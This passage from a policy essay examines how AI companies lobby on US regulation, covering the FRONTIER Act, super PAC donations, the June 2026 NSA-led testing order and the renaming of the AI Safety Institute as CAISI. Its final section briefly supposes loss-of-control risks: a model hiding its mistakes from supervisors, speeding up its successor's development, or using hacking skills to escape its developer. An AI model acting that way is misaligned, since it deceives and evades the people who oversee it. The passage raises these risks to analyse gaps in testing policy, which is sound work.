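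But congressional staff can copy text into a bill whether or not the chief executive has read it. Mowshowitz argued that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for, even if it would ideally like more. Amodei wrote in the same reply that Anthropic's advocacy everywhere was identical to what it had published. That can't be quite right if the preemption clause was too broad, because a lawmaker who adopted the draft in September would have overridden more state law than Anthropic now says it wanted, whatever the reason for the wording.

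#### The November plan

Amodei's newer plan is stronger in every row of the table. It would make risk assessments, testing and audits compulsory, and place outside evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. The plan treats federal law mainly as a minimum, which is a substantive change even from June.

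This is still only a published proposal. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that it was poorly received outside Anthropic, and a company risks little by proposing a plan that few people support. But Amodei has made the proposal easier to check against Anthropic's lobbying by promising that the company will support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to how well they fit the plan. Under that promise, Anthropic should ask the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to let states go further on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

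### What political spending can show

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have supported Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. The group planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect candidates who favour lighter AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI said in its June statement that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that it didn't direct the group or have visibility into its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns.

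Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who want AI safety rules. Amodei describes the spending as a way to counter Leading the Future.

Donations cost more than essays, so they are reasonable evidence of the general direction a donor wants policy to take. A company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to spend $20 million electing people who promise it. But a donation to a campaign group isn't tied to specific legal text. A candidate who favours safety rules might vote for disclosure, licensing or the FRONTIER Act's preemption, and we can't tell from Anthropic's gift which of these it would prefer. Donors may also be paying for access or goodwill.

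Brockman's donations are evidence of his own views, and OpenAI is right that they don't establish the company's position. They are still relevant to predicting what OpenAI will do, because he helps run it and has signed its public calls for oversight. The donations are compatible with those calls if he favours lighter regulation in general but strict rules for a few frontier developers. A donation can't show whether he does, but OpenAI's response to a bill with blocking power would be informative.

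## Can a change of language change the rules by itself?

The same testing law can work quite differently depending on which dangers the officials who carry it out have in mind. This is the best reason to take a company's choice of frame seriously. Officials who accept that AI is mainly a national security problem have reason to give testing to security agencies, classify the tests and concentrate on the harms those agencies already handle. They may also start to see any limit on American developers as helping China. All of this has happened to some extent since 2025, but it is much harder to show that the framing caused it.

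### Classified tests and the June 2026 order

In March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described dangerous AI abilities as a national security problem and wanted the Commerce Department to have a leading part in testing for them. Trump accepted that description in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order he signed on 2 June, but gave the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design the testing. They must consult NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, about the design, but the order does not name NIST as an adviser on the threshold.

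The classified benchmark measures only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Besides the voluntary preview, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is over the threshold and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get early access. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

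OpenAI published its federal blueprint on the same day and wanted evaluations to go through CAISI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought that having a civilian agency like CAISI do the testing, mostly in unclassified form, would keep it from turning into licensing. He warned that a classified process could become a permit system in practice. A developer that can't see the full benchmark can't predict whether the government will designate its model, and can't publicly dispute the result. If an NSA official then suggests waiting another month, the developer can refuse, but only without knowing what the agency found. The law firm Ropes & Gray told its clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order was voluntary in form but had "mandatory implications".

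There are good reasons for secrecy, though. If a detailed test of hacking ability were public, attackers could learn which tasks current models can do, and developers could train their models on the questions. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. Congress could divide the work, with CAISI publishing the results of unclassified tests while the NSA kept the dangerous details secret. Without such an arrangement, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly to rival companies.

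The companies' language doesn't explain all this. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview were reason enough to call in the NSA. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the agency using a model to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

The order's history also suggests that the frame left a lot undecided. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) described the final text as narrower than the one he had been due to sign. Both versions dealt with "covered frontier models". The executives seem to have changed the rule by objecting to its terms, without needing to describe the problem differently.

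### Restraint as a gift to China

In January 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended the repeal of Biden's AI order by writing that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". On this reasoning, a safety rule is a handicap if China won't adopt it too, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Sacks and calls the general idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments are betting they can win the AI race first and tidy up later. The bet makes sense only if three things are true:

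1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more security than getting there carelessly takes away.

Abiri thinks all three are false. Against the first, he cites a popular leaderboard on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Against the second, he notes that the median drug review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Against the third, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, biological weapons easier in a few years, and loss of control over AI more likely after that.

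The evidence on leads is the strongest part of the case, but someone who wants to race could answer that a country only a few months ahead needs every month of that lead. The drug example is weaker. It shows that a reformed regulator can be faster than a slow one, but not that it is faster than no regulator, and few AI models stay at the frontier for ten months.

The cases Abiri cites give mixed evidence on whether talk of a race changes the law, which is a separate question from whether the race is wise. When Cruz announced the Senate's May 2025 hearing, he said America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But the Senate rejected the moratorium he had championed, and by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill with blocking power. If the race frame made restraint unthinkable, the effect was brief.

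The companies' March 2025 submissions are his other main American evidence. OpenAI's and Google's requests for relief from state laws fit his argument well, but Anthropic's proposals for stricter chip controls and a possible testing requirement do not.

He cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI as an example of the race loosening regulation, because the final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing. Later he uses the same rules to show that China is no "wild west", because they require security assessments, one of which delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot chatbot by roughly six months. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that a government can talk constantly about winning the race and still make companies wait for approval.

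Abiri himself argues for more regulation on national security grounds, and he takes his three time horizons from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. His article is good evidence that security language doesn't always favour deregulation. Still, the race frame gives opponents of any particular rule an easy argument, and supporters then have to explain why the rule won't help China as well as why it will work.

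### Safety language can weaken oversight too

Companies can argue against binding rules without mentioning China. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that they can also do so in the language of safety science. The paper borrows legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help a company avoid an existing law and efforts to change the law. Wu's main example of avoidance was file-sharing software that made copyright hard to enforce. Yew and Judge put AI evaluations among the efforts to change the law.

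Yew and Judge object to a circular argument. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, so the public can rely on voluntary promises to act on the results. But companies also call the science of evaluation "nascent" and say legislators should therefore hold off. Governments and universities then work on improving the evaluations, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Yew and Judge argue that a safety measure can take the place of a law even when companies adopt it sincerely. They don't claim that evaluations are useless or that companies are insincere about them.

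One case is Anthropic's 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, in which Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". This argument probably helped Anthropic win some of the amendments it wanted. The amendments narrowed the bill but didn't replace it, and the company then gave the bill its cautious support.

Their European evidence is less relevant. In 2021 Google asked for open-source software to be exempt from the EU's AI Act, and the final Act exempts it, with exceptions such as high-risk uses. That is a clear success, but Google had argued on grounds of innovation, not safety. Google also argued that privacy-protecting technology would make some of the Act's data requirements impossible to meet, but the Act has no explicit exemption for such cases.

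The events of 2026 are a harder test for the theory. It would lead us to expect OpenAI and Anthropic to keep asking for voluntary evaluations, but both asked Congress for compulsory ones. Yew and Judge's argument is still relevant to who does the evaluating. They compare paid evaluators to the credit rating agencies that were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. Anthropic's leaked bill came uncomfortably close to that arrangement, because it would have let developers pay evaluators who certified themselves.

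Tran and colleagues looked for a related effect in 2,664 public comments to federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They tested whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, and the researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. This is evidence against one route of influence, but it has little bearing on Yew and Judge's argument, because the researchers counted citations, not frames, and companies also lobby in meetings and private drafts.

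### From Safety Institute to CAISI

The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute is a better test, since the government published lists of the institute's work before and after. In May 2024 the US Department of Commerce released a strategy based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024), the institute would test advanced models, write guidelines for evaluating them, do technical research and help start a global network of similar bodies. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes its scope as covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. That August the institute signed research agreements with AI companies, which the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation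 as a Barrier to Innovation* cites as a sign that government was letting industry lead.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the new list of tasks.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST |
| Testing | Advanced models; evaluation guidelines; technical research | Unclassified evaluations of American and foreign models; guidelines on security |
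| Harms | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"; back doors and foreign influence in rivals' models |
| Companies | Agreements signed in August | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; industry's main contact in government |
| Abroad | Help to launch a global safety network | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation; seek US dominance of standards |
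| Staff | New leadership team from universities, industry and government | No changes or figures announced |

Testing continued in the same agency and still by agreement with the companies, including OpenAI, which had an agreement with CAISI that August. Individual rights and public safety disappeared from the list of harms, and CAISI gained the job of opposing other countries' rules, which the old institute did not have. The comparison of staffing is the least certain. Lutnick announced no cuts, but a year later OpenAI was still asking Congress to give CAISI expert staff and secure computers, so CAISI evidently hadn't been given enough people for its longer list of tasks.

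Observers mostly emphasised different rows of this table. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about the testing and Carvao about the purpose. But neither version of the institute could require a test or stop a release, so the renaming didn't change developers' duties.

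Lutnick's own explanation counts against the idea that security language naturally serves deregulation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he still gave CAISI security tests to run.

The name may change again. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, keeping the initials but replacing "Standards" with "Security".

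Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The change went beyond the name. As Kraus noted, the institute also said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. As in the United States, the institute kept its testing work but dropped some social harms from its focus. Secrecy does not reliably distinguish civilian bodies from security agencies either. Yew and Judge cite reporting that the British institute, which answers to a science ministry, often keeps its results private.

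### New frames seldom take over

The main evidence against the idea that language has much effect on policy comes from a large study of lobbying in Washington. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, asked how often advocates change what a policy debate is about. Famous successes, such as the phrase "partial birth abortion", can't show this, because failed attempts are rarely written about. The same project led to a 2009 book, whose manuscript is Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008).

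The researchers drew a random sample of interest groups from official lobbying reports and asked a lobbyist at each about their most recent issue. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the sale of bear organs. They interviewed 315 people, including opponents and officials, and called one person per issue again 18 to 24 months later to ask whether the arguments had changed. They also checked documents and news coverage.

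New frames had emerged on only four of the 98 issues, or four of 85 if we leave out those that seemed already settled at the first interview. In three cases the new frame joined the old ones without displacing them. In one of these, the incoming Bush administration recast a ban on building roads in national forests as a question of local control. The frame changed completely only in the debate over an old tax on telephone bills. Phone companies wanted Congress to abolish it, but then the economy weakened, and the discussion shifted to the revenue the government would lose.

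The researchers found several reasons for this stability. Opponents watch each other closely and fight back. Groups have also spent years collecting evidence for their existing arguments, and they can't easily change their message without upsetting their allies.

The 4% figure doesn't carry over to AI very well. Most of the sampled issues were well advanced, and the researchers stressed that they had not studied how issues are first framed. Frontier AI was new to Congress in 2023, with no settled agency or definitions. The researchers also counted a change only if the whole debate shifted, so a company giving a new reason for an old request would not have counted. They wrote that when the wrong people are in power, a lobby is more likely to change its emphasis than to try to redefine the issue, and gave the example of an environmental group that turns to market-based arguments under conservatives.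 OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in March 2025.

The study's scepticism about who causes such changes applies better to AI. In the debates it covered, a recession and a new president changed the terms more than any clever phrase did. In AI, Trump's return, DeepSeek's R1 and the hacking abilities of Mythos all came from outside the companies' policy teams, or at least weren't matters of wording. A company speaking alone also has little effect, according to European evidence. Junk and Rasmussen (2019), in *Framing by the Flock*, analysed news coverage of lobbying on 50 issues in five countries and found that a frame affected an advocate's success when a whole camp of like-minded groups backed it. By that standard, the national security frame of 2025 had a better chance than most, because nearly everyone used it. But its users wanted different things, so it is unclear what would have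 counted as success.

### Translating safety into security

If the government is hostile to the word "safety", describing a safety request in security terms may be the only way to get it accepted. Kraus described a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. In that climate, an official could defend tests for cyberattacks and chemical weapons much more easily than a safety institute. Anthropic had asked the administration to preserve the institute for national security reasons, and the administration did, under the name CAISI. The institute was still there when the administration became alarmed about AI in 2026, and in May the administration gave it the job of reviewing models, Platformer reported.

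We can't know whether the institute would have closed if its supporters had kept talking about safety. MacKenzie thought it survived because it had support from both parties and from industry, which might have been enough regardless of the wording. But changing the wording had few downsides in 2025, and losing the institute's testers would have been hard to reverse.

The objection is that changing the language leaves out some risks, the most serious of which is loss of control. A model that can't break into a hospital's network or help design a nerve agent would pass every test for the risks Lutnick named, even if nobody had checked whether it hides its mistakes from its supervisors or how much it speeds up the building of its successor. Cyber tests would catch part of the problem, since a model would probably need hacking skills to escape its developer's control, but they wouldn't show whether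 it was inclined to try. Lutnick's word "demonstrable" makes this worse, because a loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

The effect of the narrower wording therefore depends on where it appears. Lutnick introduced his three risks with "such as", so CAISI could study loss of control without new instructions. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint asks CAISI to work on recursive self-improvement. The June 2026 order, however, uses the narrower wording in a definition. Only a model's cyber capabilities can make it a "covered frontier model", and covering any other danger would require a new order or an act of Congress.
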